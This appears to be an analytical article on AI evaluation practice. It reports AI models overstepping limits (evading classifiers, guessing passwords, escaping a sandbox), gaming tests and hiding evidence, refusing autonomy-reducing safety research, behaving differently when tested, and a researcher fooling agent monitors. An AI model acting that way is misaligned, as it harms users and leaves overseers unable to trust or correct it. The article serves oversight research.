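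An error in a baseline can also reverse a comparison. When Anthropic corrected Claude Opus 4's cheating rate from 5% to 19%, it also corrected the rate for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, from 10% to 7%. Opus 4 had appeared to cheat less often than Sonnet 4, but the corrected rates showed that it cheated more often. The corrections went in opposite directions, so nobody could have inferred one from the other.

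The machine that runs the model can affect its score. Kaplan's results for an unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between servers, so an evaluator who compares today's results with last year's could mistake a difference between machines for a change in behaviour. Rerunning the old model on the same server as the new one avoids this. If the old model is no longer available, saved results can correct only some mistakes, such as METR's, which was in the analysis, so it could recalculate its horizons.

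## Reporting that nothing new was found

Evaluators often find nothing alarming when they repeat an evaluation. They then have to summarize that result in a sentence, which other people will quote without the numbers behind it.

### What common phrases support

| Phrase | Who uses it | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| "failed to find significant evidence" | Evaluators, about a danger they looked for | The search did not uncover the danger | How hard they looked |
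| "no significant difference" | Anyone comparing two versions | Chance could explain the gap between the scores | How large the true gap could be |
| "no new concerning alignment properties" | Anthropic, about Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic saw no worrying behaviour that earlier models lacked | Whether old problems remain |
| "consistent with this determination" | Anthropic, about outside tests of Claude Opus 5.5 | The outside findings did not contradict Anthropic's | Whether the tests could have contradicted them |
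| "remain relevant" | Anthropic, about outside tests of Claude Opus 4, after it had updated the model to Opus 4.1 | Readers can learn something from the old results | Which of the old results still hold |

The sentence about Opus 5 comes from the summary at the front of its system card. Later in the card, Anthropic writes more cautiously that the model "does not appear to have more concerning alignment properties" than Claude Fable 5. It also describes behaviour that many readers would call concerning. In rare cases during internal use, Opus 5 tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions to finish a task. An intermediate snapshot that had lost access to a service tried to log back in by guessing common passwords. Attempts to get around restrictions or access a service illegitimately occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, about as often as with Claude Mythos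 5. This behaviour is therefore not new, and the summary is accurate, but it does not mean that Anthropic saw nothing concerning.

Anthropic's comparison of capabilities is easier to judge because it includes scores and error ranges. On the company's index, which combines many benchmarks, Opus 5 scored 162.1 (95% range 158.0 to 167.3) and Mythos 5 scored 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4). Anthropic calls the two "statistically indistinguishable", but readers can't tell from that phrase alone how large the gap could be. If the errors are independent, the 95% range for the gap runs from about 5 points in favour of Mythos 5 to 7 points in favour of Opus 5.

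The phrase about Opus 5.5 is a developer's summary of other people's work. Anthropic concluded that the model was far from replacing its researchers and that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its development, then added that the results of external testing were consistent with this. METR (2026), one of the outside testers, describes its evaluation as preliminary. METR had access for ten business days and used five tasks. It examined whether using Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's AI research, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR did not set out to verify that Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policies, and it did not assess alignment.

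A finding is consistent with any conclusion it doesn't contradict, so even a test too weak to detect a problem could produce a consistent finding. The phrase would be more informative if Anthropic had named a result that would have changed its conclusion. The card does include METR's summary, so readers can compare it with Anthropic's account. That is harder for someone who reads only the introduction to Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), which mentions that METR and a company called Frontier Design tested the model before release.

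METR worded its verdict on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max more usefully. It called the model a "low-risk incremental improvement" with respect to two named dangers, automated AI research and rogue replication (a model copying itself and operating outside human control), so a reader can tell that the verdict doesn't cover hacking or biological weapons. It also listed the kinds of risk-critical change that could have undermined the verdict: changes to the model's architecture, its training incentives, or what it can access and do.

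### AISI's search for sabotage

The strength of a null result as evidence depends on the search behind it. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) give an unusually detailed account of a search that found nothing in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They tested whether four models, working as research assistants inside an AI company, would sabotage AI safety research. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5 and three Claude models: Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5.

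Each test was a simulation run in software that imitated Anthropic's coding app. Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the tested models, played the user and generated the simulated tool output. The scenarios varied in the purpose of the research, the task, whether the research would alter the tested model itself, and whether the model worked alone or with a user. Every scenario gave the model chances to do the work badly on purpose.

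An automatic grader flagged a small share of the conversations as sabotage. The researchers read some of these and judged every one they read to be a false alarm, mostly cases where the model had given reasonable grounds for an imperfect choice. They report no instances of sabotage and call this "initial evidence" against such a tendency in the Opus 4.5 snapshot. The cautious wording is appropriate because the search had several gaps.

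Reading the flagged conversations can correct false alarms, but it can't reveal sabotage that the grader missed. The researchers had no confirmed case of sabotage to calibrate the grader against, so its miss rate is unknown.

The Opus 4.5 snapshot and Sonnet 4.5 also refused many of the tasks, sometimes because they objected to research that would reduce a model's autonomy. A model can't sabotage a task it refuses, so refusals reduce the number of real trials. If a model refuses 40 of 100 tasks and does the other 60 honestly, the upper limit on its sabotage rate by the 3/n rule is 5% (3/60), not 3% (3/100).

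With reasoning on, the Opus 4.5 snapshot mentioned that it might be in a test in 17.1% of cases, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the researchers couldn't see its reasoning, so this is much weaker evidence that it didn't recognize a test than a zero from one of the Claude models would have been.

The researchers made the simulation realistic. When they ran ordinary coding tasks through it and paired the transcripts with real ones, the best model picked out the simulated one 62% of the time, against 50% for guessing. All the Claude models could still tell the sabotage scenarios from real use. This was largely because the tasks were more sensitive than a coding assistant's normal work, so a more convincing simulation probably wouldn't solve the problem.

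If a model recognises that it is being tested, that undermines the result only if the model behaves differently because of it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 contains some evidence that this can happen. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested, Opus 4.8 cooperated moderately more with misuse and deceived more often without prompting. The experiment isn't conclusive, because suppressing one meaningless pattern reduced the model's remarks about testing by roughly as much.

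Souly and colleagues add that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident it wouldn't be noticed, or after a trigger they didn't try. They also tested a limited set of research tasks and didn't test other routes to harm, such as corrupting training data or steering a company's decisions. Summarizing the result as "AISI found the model to be aligned" would therefore overstate it.

### Saturated tests and weak elicitation

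A test can also stop being able to rule anything out. Anthropic tested its models on a set of automated research tasks, reasoning that a model that failed them could not speed up AI research much. Opus 5 beats the thresholds for top human performance on all but two of them. On one task it made a piece of code 449 times faster, and a 300-fold gain corresponds to 40 hours of human work. Anthropic still publishes these scores but no longer relies on them.

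Its conclusion that Opus 5 can't automate AI research now rests mainly on its staff's experience of working with the model. The capability index and internal measures of research speed, which it publishes only in part, provide further support. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, complains that the company is "going on vibes". Staff experience is real evidence, since it comes from the work the model would have to take over, but outsiders can't repeat it, and it doesn't produce a score to compare with the next evaluation.

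A low score is hard to interpret when elicitation was weak. One test measured whether Claude Opus 4.6 could choose how often to take harmful one-off actions to gain the most from them. Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 4.6* that weak elicitation undermined Anthropic's own confidence in the result. He would assume that future models have this skill, and he would distrust any failure, because a model that wanted to deceive its testers would have a reason to fail.

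Anthropic's biology evidence for Opus 5 raises a similar problem. The model matched or slightly exceeded Mythos 5 on automated tests, yet Anthropic judged it less capable of helping to develop novel weapons. Anthropic gives a small experiment as an example. A model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to one target but not to its near-identical relative. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early snapshot of Opus 5 produced 17 unranked designs on its first attempt and none on its second, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work.

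The experiment shows a weakness that the automated tests missed. But it consists of three runs, and a determined user might fix the problem by telling the model to check less. Anthropic concedes that even experts find it hard to bring out everything a model can do in science. Opus 5 may be the weaker model, but that conclusion has less support than a claim about a dangerous capability should have.

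### METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol

METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and its results were unusually awkward to report, mostly for reasons other than access. OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up OpenAI's harness, and updated answers to METR's questions about the company's practices.

The model's estimated time horizon depends on how METR scores attempts in which the model cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the tests that would decide its score.

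| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model might have solved some of these tasks honestly |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Several informative long tasks have no data left |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not reported | The model gets credit for work it did not do |

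METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Even without the cheating, so capable a model would have been hard to measure with these tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks in the suite take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The problem goes beyond one model. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

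METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not fully automate AI research because the long-term trend and benchmark scores from OpenAI both suggested that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones. For the same reasons, METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach the critical level for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework.

This judgement is sensible, but it is a different kind of evidence from a measurement. A trend shows where a new model is likely to fall, but it can't reveal whether that model has departed from the trend. The benchmark scores could reveal that, but they came from the developer. METR's report is trustworthy largely because it explains all this. If METR had published only the 11.3 hours and the same conclusion, readers would have assumed that the conclusion followed from the number.

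METR focused on capability and did not fully assess alignment. It saw overt misbehaviour, including cheating and attempts to conceal it. OpenAI also told METR about internal incidents, in some of which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and disclosed these incidents, because a company that catches them would probably also catch something worse, such as a model that systematically seeks power.

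That inference is open to doubt, because catching clumsy misconduct is weak evidence that skilful misconduct would be caught. METR largely accepts this point and could become more worried if future models misbehave far less, because the models may have learned to avoid detection. A clean report on the next model could therefore reflect either better behaviour or better concealment. METR doesn't think a traditional test before release can distinguish the two, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

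### "No worse than its predecessor"

A developer can avoid some of these difficulties by claiming only that the new model is no worse than one it has already assessed. Anthropic rates the alignment risk of Opus 5 as very low partly because the model seems no more worrying than Fable 5. The Fable 5 assessment updates an earlier one for Claude Mythos Preview. If Anthropic overlooked a dangerous tendency in Mythos Preview, both later comparisons could be accurate and the risk rating for Opus 5 could still be wrong.

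The system card for Opus 4.8 shows that such a comparison can miss cases where a model is weaker overall but stronger at something dangerous. Anthropic wrote no new Risk Report for Opus 4.8 because the model did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. But Opus 4.8 outperformed Mythos Preview on two biology tests, one on evading checks on DNA orders and one on predicting the properties of RNA, though Anthropic discounted these results.

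Anthropic had also rewritten its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. The test used to be whether a model could help people make and use such weapons, and is now whether it could replace the scarce experts they would otherwise need. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that falls short of the new threshold might have crossed the old one.

A good mark from a model's predecessor is weaker evidence than one from an unrelated judge, because models with similar training may miss the same problems. Opus 4.7 summarised Opus 4.8's training transcripts and scored how well the newer model followed Anthropic's written principles, and a variant of Opus 4.7 helped to question it in the behavioural audit. Tests by AISI and the company Andon Labs reduced this problem, though they covered fewer scenarios.

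The best reply is that fully investigating every model would waste effort. Anthropic says it may omit expensive work such as uplift trials on models that don't push the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change the risk assessment. Its staff can then study the most capable model in more depth. A weaker model also adds little danger if the public can already use a stronger one. Mowshowitz finds this reasoning sensible for Opus 5, as long as someone has confirmed that its higher speed and lower price don't change the conclusion.

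The reply is convincing for dangerous capabilities when the developer studied the stronger model thoroughly and the new one scores lower on each of them. It is less convincing for alignment, because a weaker model can have a bad tendency that the stronger one lacks, and a flaw they share can still be unacceptable. A report that uses this comparison should therefore identify the original full assessment, give its date, and list the dangers it did not cover.

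### Approval rights and redactions

Readers of a clean report also need to know who could change it. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's GPT-5.6 Sol report before publication. METR's informal understanding was that they would check only for confidential information, and it made no changes to its conclusions or tone because of their review. METR was also free to publish anything based only on public information. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft, and METR then signed off on the final text.

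Neither case is evidence that a developer softened a finding. But a developer's power to remove findings makes a clean report less reliable, even if the developer rarely uses it. Suppose evaluators test 100 models and find a serious problem in 20, and developers remove the finding from ten of those 20 reports. Readers then see 90 clean reports and can't tell which ten of them, or one in nine, omit a serious problem.

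Developers sometimes allow evaluators to publish criticism. METR relied on Anthropic for access to unpublished material, yet published its view that Anthropic's case on automated research was inadequately supported. One such example doesn't show that every negative verdict is published.

When a developer removes passages from the public version of a document, the public may see a conclusion without the evidence for it. An evaluator can help if it sees both versions. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerns Claude Opus 4.6, covers the redactions as well as the argument.

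Even then, the reviewed document can change. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of that report, dated 11 February and 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the second. METR promised to update its review if changes materially affected its opinions. Without that promise, Anthropic could have cited the review to support a text that METR had never seen.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* also draws on non-public material, so readers have to trust METR instead of Anthropic on some points. That is an improvement, but they still can't check the reasoning. Any report that relies on non-public material should state who reviewed the draft, what they removed, and whether a removal affected a conclusion. The evaluator needs to secure the right to publish those facts before it begins testing.

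### A model statement

Suppose the evaluator for the airline in the first section returns after the friendliness training and compares the new version, B, with the old one, A. The invented statement below ends with a sentence the airline can quote, because the airline will want a short version and would otherwise write its own.

| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Version | The evaluator tested version B from 2 to 13 March, in English, with the airline's system prompt, booking tool and filter. The airline made B by fine-tuning version A on 4,000 friendly chats. The evaluator assessed A in full last September. |
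| Question | Does B make more mistakes than A on ordinary questions, and does it disclose other passengers' bookings? Before testing, the evaluator set a margin of one percentage point for additional mistakes. |
| Tests run | Both versions answered the same 2,500 questions. A got 50 wrong and B got 55 wrong: B corrected ten of A's mistakes and made 15 new ones. All 600 attempts to obtain another passenger's booking from B failed. B still promises a refund on infant fares that the rules do not allow. |
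| Tests carried over | A found one in twenty of the known loopholes in the fare rules. The evaluator did not repeat this test, because friendly chats teach a model very little about fare rules. |
| Smallest detectable effect | The comparison had an 80% chance of detecting an increase of half a percentage point in mistakes. The measured increase is 0.2 points, with a 95% upper limit of 0.53, which is within the margin. For attempts like those tested, the 95% upper limit on disclosures is 0.5%. |
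| Assumptions | The airline says that customers use version B, that the training data contained none of the test questions, and that it changed nothing else. The evaluator did not verify this. |
| Exclusions | The evaluator did not test other languages, conversations of more than ten messages or attacks by skilled hackers. It cannot rule out behaviour that B hides when it suspects a test. |
| Developer's review | The airline read the draft to check for confidential information and removed nothing. |
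| Events that void the statement | The airline trains the model again, changes its system prompt or filter, or gives it a new tool, such as a search of the fare rules. Someone confirms that B has disclosed a booking. Six months pass. |
| Sentence for quotation | "On ordinary questions in English, version B makes at most about half a percentage point more mistakes than version A, and it still promises a refund that the fare rules do not allow." |

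## Conclusions meant to cover later versions

The airline's statement stops applying as soon as the airline trains its model again, and the evaluator has to start over. Frontier developers update their models so often that an evaluator who re-tests each version is usually behind. METR has therefore tried to write conclusions that also cover models it hasn't tested. Some apply to any weaker model, some are forecasts about a developer's next models, and the most recent cover a whole company over a period of time.

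### Any less capable model

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic claimed that Claude Opus 4.6 and any less capable Anthropic model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR kept the same scope when it reviewed the claim in May, and noted in a footnote that its review did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model.

Extending the claim to weaker models makes sense for a capability. If nobody can get Opus 4.6 to do a researcher's job, even with good tools and prompts, nobody can get a model that is worse at research to do it. One upper bound can therefore cover many older, smaller and cheaper models without testing each one, provided that the bound is right for the strongest model and the others are weaker at the task in question.

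METR thought Anthropic had not established the bound. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's automated tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was a chance below 50%, so the result would have looked just as reassuring if all 16 had put the chance at 40%.

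Five of the 16 participants at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR worried that selective follow-ups could push answers towards lower risk, though it had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence from outside the Risk Report. It cited its own evaluations and the lack of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating any key field. METR would probably have disagreed with only the evidence in the original report. The outside evidence also applies to weaker models, since people who couldn't automate a field with Opus 4.6 would be unlikely to do so with a less capable one.

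The claim about "any field" has less support. Anthropic assumed that models would automate AI research before other sciences, so it treated AI research as an early warning for them. METR thought this was probably correct but wanted an explicit argument, and it lacked the expertise to check the claim for biology or cybersecurity.

"Less capable" can also be ambiguous, as the biology results for Claude Opus 4.8 showed. Anthropic's strongest model in July 2026, which it used only internally, was better than Mythos 5 in some areas and worse in others. An evaluator therefore has to compare models on the dangerous capability. A small model trained intensively on one hazardous subject would still look weak on a general index.

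### Why the argument fails for propensity

Propensities depend heavily on training, so a weaker model may well do things that a stronger one would refuse. When Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on the same datasets, Ministral-3-14B ended up behaving much worse than the far larger Llama-3.3-70B. An airline that replaced its assistant with a cheaper, weaker model could be fairly confident that the new one would find fewer loopholes in the fare rules, but not that it would make fewer false promises of refunds.

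An earlier METR review covered both capability and propensity. In 2025 Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low for Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and future models within a defined "scope of applicability". METR agreed that the risk was low for all of these models. METR used confidential details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4 to judge whether it was in scope. Anthropic also gave METR estimates of how much effective compute had grown between models, which METR could not directly verify.

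METR fully accepted Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 was unreliable on long, complex tasks. It mostly accepted that the model couldn't hide its reasoning on such tasks and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR suspected that reinforcement learning could teach a model to misbehave without writing anything suspicious in its reasoning. Anthropic first told METR that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible.

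That pressure can differ between models, so evidence that one model's reasoning is honest doesn't automatically apply to a smaller one. METR could accept the wider conclusion largely because Opus 4 wasn't capable enough for METR's doubts about propensity to matter much. A weaker model with bad intentions would also be too limited to cause a catastrophe, but it could still lie to customers or cheat on tasks.

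The argument also weakens as models improve. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" between its first and second Risk Reports.

### From "incremental development" to a six-month forecast

A bound on weaker models doesn't cover a more capable successor. METR first tried to cover successors when it evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes that work as a step forward in assessing the risk from a new model "or near-future models". METR concluded that further "incremental development" of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to pose a danger through rogue replication, or through AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold or otherwise sets off an intelligence explosion.

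METR defined incremental development as a capability gain no larger than that from OpenAI's o3 model to GPT-5, with no meaningful risk-relevant change to the model's architecture or to what it can access and do. In November, METR judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max met this definition. The time horizon had risen only modestly, and the length of task completed 80% of the time had risen from 26 minutes to about 30.

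METR noted in a footnote that this definition was circular. The conclusion covered any model that had improved by less than a certain amount, so a new model had to be measured before anyone could tell whether it was covered. METR decided to define future forecasts by inputs such as elapsed time or computing power instead, and immediately did so by forecasting how capable OpenAI's models could become over the next six months.

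The calculation had three steps:

1. METR repeatedly drew random samples from its time-horizon data, a method called bootstrapping. Each sample gave one estimate of the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and one estimate of how fast OpenAI's models had been improving.
2. In each sample, METR extended the growth into the future, starting from a date 60 days in the past. This allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had equally capable models in-house some time before the release.
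3. For each future date, METR took the 97.5th percentile, the value that only 2.5% of the samples exceeded.

The resulting worst case was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR had chosen the 60-day offset before OpenAI told it anything relevant, and confidential information later made it more confident in its upper bound.

A simplified version shows where a figure of this size comes from:

projected horizon = current horizon × 2^((months ahead + 2) / doubling time in months)

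The exponent is seven months divided by the doubling time, because mid-November to mid-April is five months and the 60-day offset adds two. METR had found a long-run doubling time of about seven months and a more recent one of about four months. The table applies the formula to METR's central estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and to the top of its 95% range.

| Current horizon | Doubling time | Projected horizon, mid-April 2026 |
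|---|---|---|
| 2 hours 42 minutes | 7 months | 5.4 hours |
| 2 hours 42 minutes | 4 months | 9.1 hours |
| 5 hours 50 minutes | 7 months | 11.7 hours |
| 5 hours 50 minutes | 4 months | 19.6 hours |

METR's figure of 13 hours 25 minutes is below the last row because few samples combine a very high starting point with very fast growth. METR believed most other ways of extending the trend would also give less than 20 hours, so it used that as its bound.

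METR then had to argue that a 20-hour time horizon was too short to be dangerous. A model with that horizon would still fail about half the time at projects such as rebuilding a Flash video game by playing it. Unless reliability improved greatly, the length of task it could complete 80% of the time would be about a quarter as long. To speed up research tenfold, people would have to hand over nearly all engineering with little checking, since properly reviewing code can take more than a tenth of the time needed to write it. METR had also seen that agents usually do worse in messy real settings than on its tests. Some agents could solve hour-long coding problems but made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine.

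The forecast assumed no exceptional breakthrough in algorithms and no especially large increase in computing power. METR warned that it had been making such projections for only about eight months.

### How the forecast turned out

OpenAI's next models stayed well below the bound. METR put GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, at 6 hours 34 minutes, and GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, at 6 hours 30 minutes. The figure for GPT-5.4 was about 6 hours, or 13 hours if cheating counts as success.

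These numbers aren't directly comparable with the forecast, because METR enlarged its suite in January 2026 and removed some flawed tasks, as *METR Time Horizons* explains. The new suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 56%, from 137 minutes to 214, with no change to the model. If the same factor applies to the forecast, its bound rises from 13 hours 25 minutes to about 21 hours. METR's software correction in March could lower that to about 17 hours at the lowest. Both adjustments are rough, but a horizon of 6 hours is far below 17.

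This success is only modest evidence for the method, because METR set the bound so high that ordinary progress was unlikely to exceed it. METR also meant the bound to cover models that OpenAI had built but not released, but the later measurements are only of released models.

METR would also have struggled to measure a model at the bound. To find the longest horizon its old suite could measure, it constructed a hypothetical model that matched the best result of any real model on each task. This composite had a horizon of only about 10 hours, or about 15 and a half without the faulty tasks. The newer suite reached its limits soon afterwards. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol a month after the six-month window closed, and the estimated range for its horizon was too wide to show whether it was above or below 20 hours.

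In making the forecast, METR also did not assess the alignment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max or the risk that models would sabotage work inside an AI company. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated environment and carried out a multi-day attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. The attack eventually involved hundreds of agents. It doesn't contradict the forecast, which had expired and was about what models could do. But a customer who took "low risk" to describe how OpenAI's models would behave would have been badly misled.

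### Assessing the company

METR now favours periodic assessments of developers over assessments of single models at release. Its first periodic assessment, published as its first Frontier Risk Report, covered the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw reasoning. The companies also supplied confidential information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast capabilities were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with that company on which confidential facts could be published, and then wrote one public report on all four companies.

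METR assessed whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. It expected more robust deployments to become much more plausible within months.

This conclusion covers unreleased models as well as public ones, so it doesn't depend on which checkpoint a company eventually launches. It can also account for a company's defences, which no test of a model alone can measure. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking the software that monitors its agents. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also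 covered the researcher's notes. Current models depend on written reasoning for hard tasks, so METR thought the same attack would be very hard for an AI agent.

A broader assessment is also less exact. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results can vary for more reasons when evaluators move from a model to a system to many interacting agents. METR based its verdict on judgements about incidents, interviews and defences, which can't be rerun like a set of test questions. If the next report is more worrying, readers may find it hard to tell how much of the difference comes from changes at the companies and how much from changes in METR's access or judgement.

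### The second round

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR staff investigated how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic.

Anthropic has set a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company said in its August Risk Report that it did not believe its models had reached this threshold, and it invited METR to investigate. METR spent 11 weeks with internal test scores, training data and staff, and conducted about 15 interviews.

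METR concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Mowshowitz quotes these findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, along with a comment by Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold. Anthropic's claim in August may have been true at the time, but within three months it was in serious doubt.

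The result supports one of METR's objections from May. Anthropic had argued that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate research. METR replied that AI could greatly speed up research while people still directed it. In the autumn, Anthropic's staff told METR that the acceleration came mainly from AI assisting researchers and less from fully autonomous work.

The result also shows that forecasts based on past trends can be too low, because a developer's progress can evidently speed up sharply. Anthropic's benchmark scores began rising about 1.9 times as fast around October 2025, a month before METR published its forecast, although that forecast was for OpenAI and used a different measure.

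Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed much of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted material. METR concedes in *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of the report, that the public has to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal.

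### Assurance levels and annual audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can compare how thorough different company assessments were. The levels range from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. METR's first round was much closer to the lower end, because it lasted four weeks and relied heavily on what the companies chose to share.

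Labels like these would help most when an auditor evaluates a model again. If the auditor reports no serious problem at a high level one year and at a low level the next, the second result is weaker evidence. If the two reports used the same words and left out the level, a reader would probably take them as equal.

Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, so companies won't be able to drop out of them quietly. But a time horizon that doubles every seven months grows more than threefold between annual audits, and one that doubles every four months grows eightfold. An auditor's finding about a developer's security or monitoring could stay accurate for most of the year, but an upper bound on what its models can do probably wouldn't.

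### Embedded evaluators

Evaluators embedded in a company could notice changes between formal reports. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September 2026 to bring in such evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Later that month, executives of six companies signed a voluntary White House document that included a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

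Anthropic first named Accenture, a consultancy. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group and that Anthropic would pay for the work directly. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

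Anthropic's arrangement with METR is much stronger. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the six have company laptops, office space and access close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic gave up the right to block their publications. It can ask for redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms clearly improve on those of the August to October investigation. METR is so far the only evaluator with this level of access, and groups on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers still need its permission to publish.

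OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months and will examine four claims:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

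The first claim could extend to later models better than any test score, because it concerns how OpenAI trains. If the company keeps the same methods and rewards, the finding is still informative about the next model, though stronger models may exploit weaknesses that earlier ones missed. If OpenAI changes the rewards, someone has to examine them again. An evaluator with continuing access could learn of the change when it happens, but Apollo's team is due to leave after four months.

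Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say that OpenAI has declined to attest. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

Embedded evaluators also depend on staff who are willing to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn, and two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said they had violated its policies on sensitive information, as CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, so an evaluator may hear less than its contract allows.

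### Cost, delay and the freedom to withdraw

Assessing a company takes far more work than testing a model. METR had ten business days for its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, while Apollo's six people worked for four months, or two person-years in total. Visits of that size to four companies twice a year would take 16 person-years annually, not counting the companies' own staff time.

Third-party evaluation is limited by staff as well as money. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*, but its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was struggling to hire enough researchers, Business Standard reports. Embedding six people at one company therefore probably means fewer evaluations elsewhere, including of developers that never invited evaluators in.

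Even a thorough review can be out of date when it appears. METR began its review of Anthropic's February report on 6 March and published it on 8 May. By then Mythos Preview existed, and it was more capable than any model the review covered. Anthropic's August report described the situation as of 15 July, before the release of Claude Opus 5. METR published its review of that report's section on automated research on 5 November, almost four months after 15 July.

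Repeated assessments can correct old mistakes, though. According to rud.is, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier in the August report, and revised its view of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons for the earlier period. A single assessment before each release might never have revealed the gap, because the company believed the safeguard was working.

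The companies' freedom to withdraw is harder to correct for. In the first Frontier Risk Report, any company could leave without explanation before it had approved the release of its confidential information. The companies had no right to approve the public text, and METR sent them a draft only as a courtesy. But METR also admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to its conclusions, partly to protect its working relationships.

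Suppose an evaluator invites five companies and the one with the weakest monitoring leaves halfway through. If the public report covers the other four without mentioning that a fifth took part, it could be accurate in every detail and still make the industry look safer than it is.

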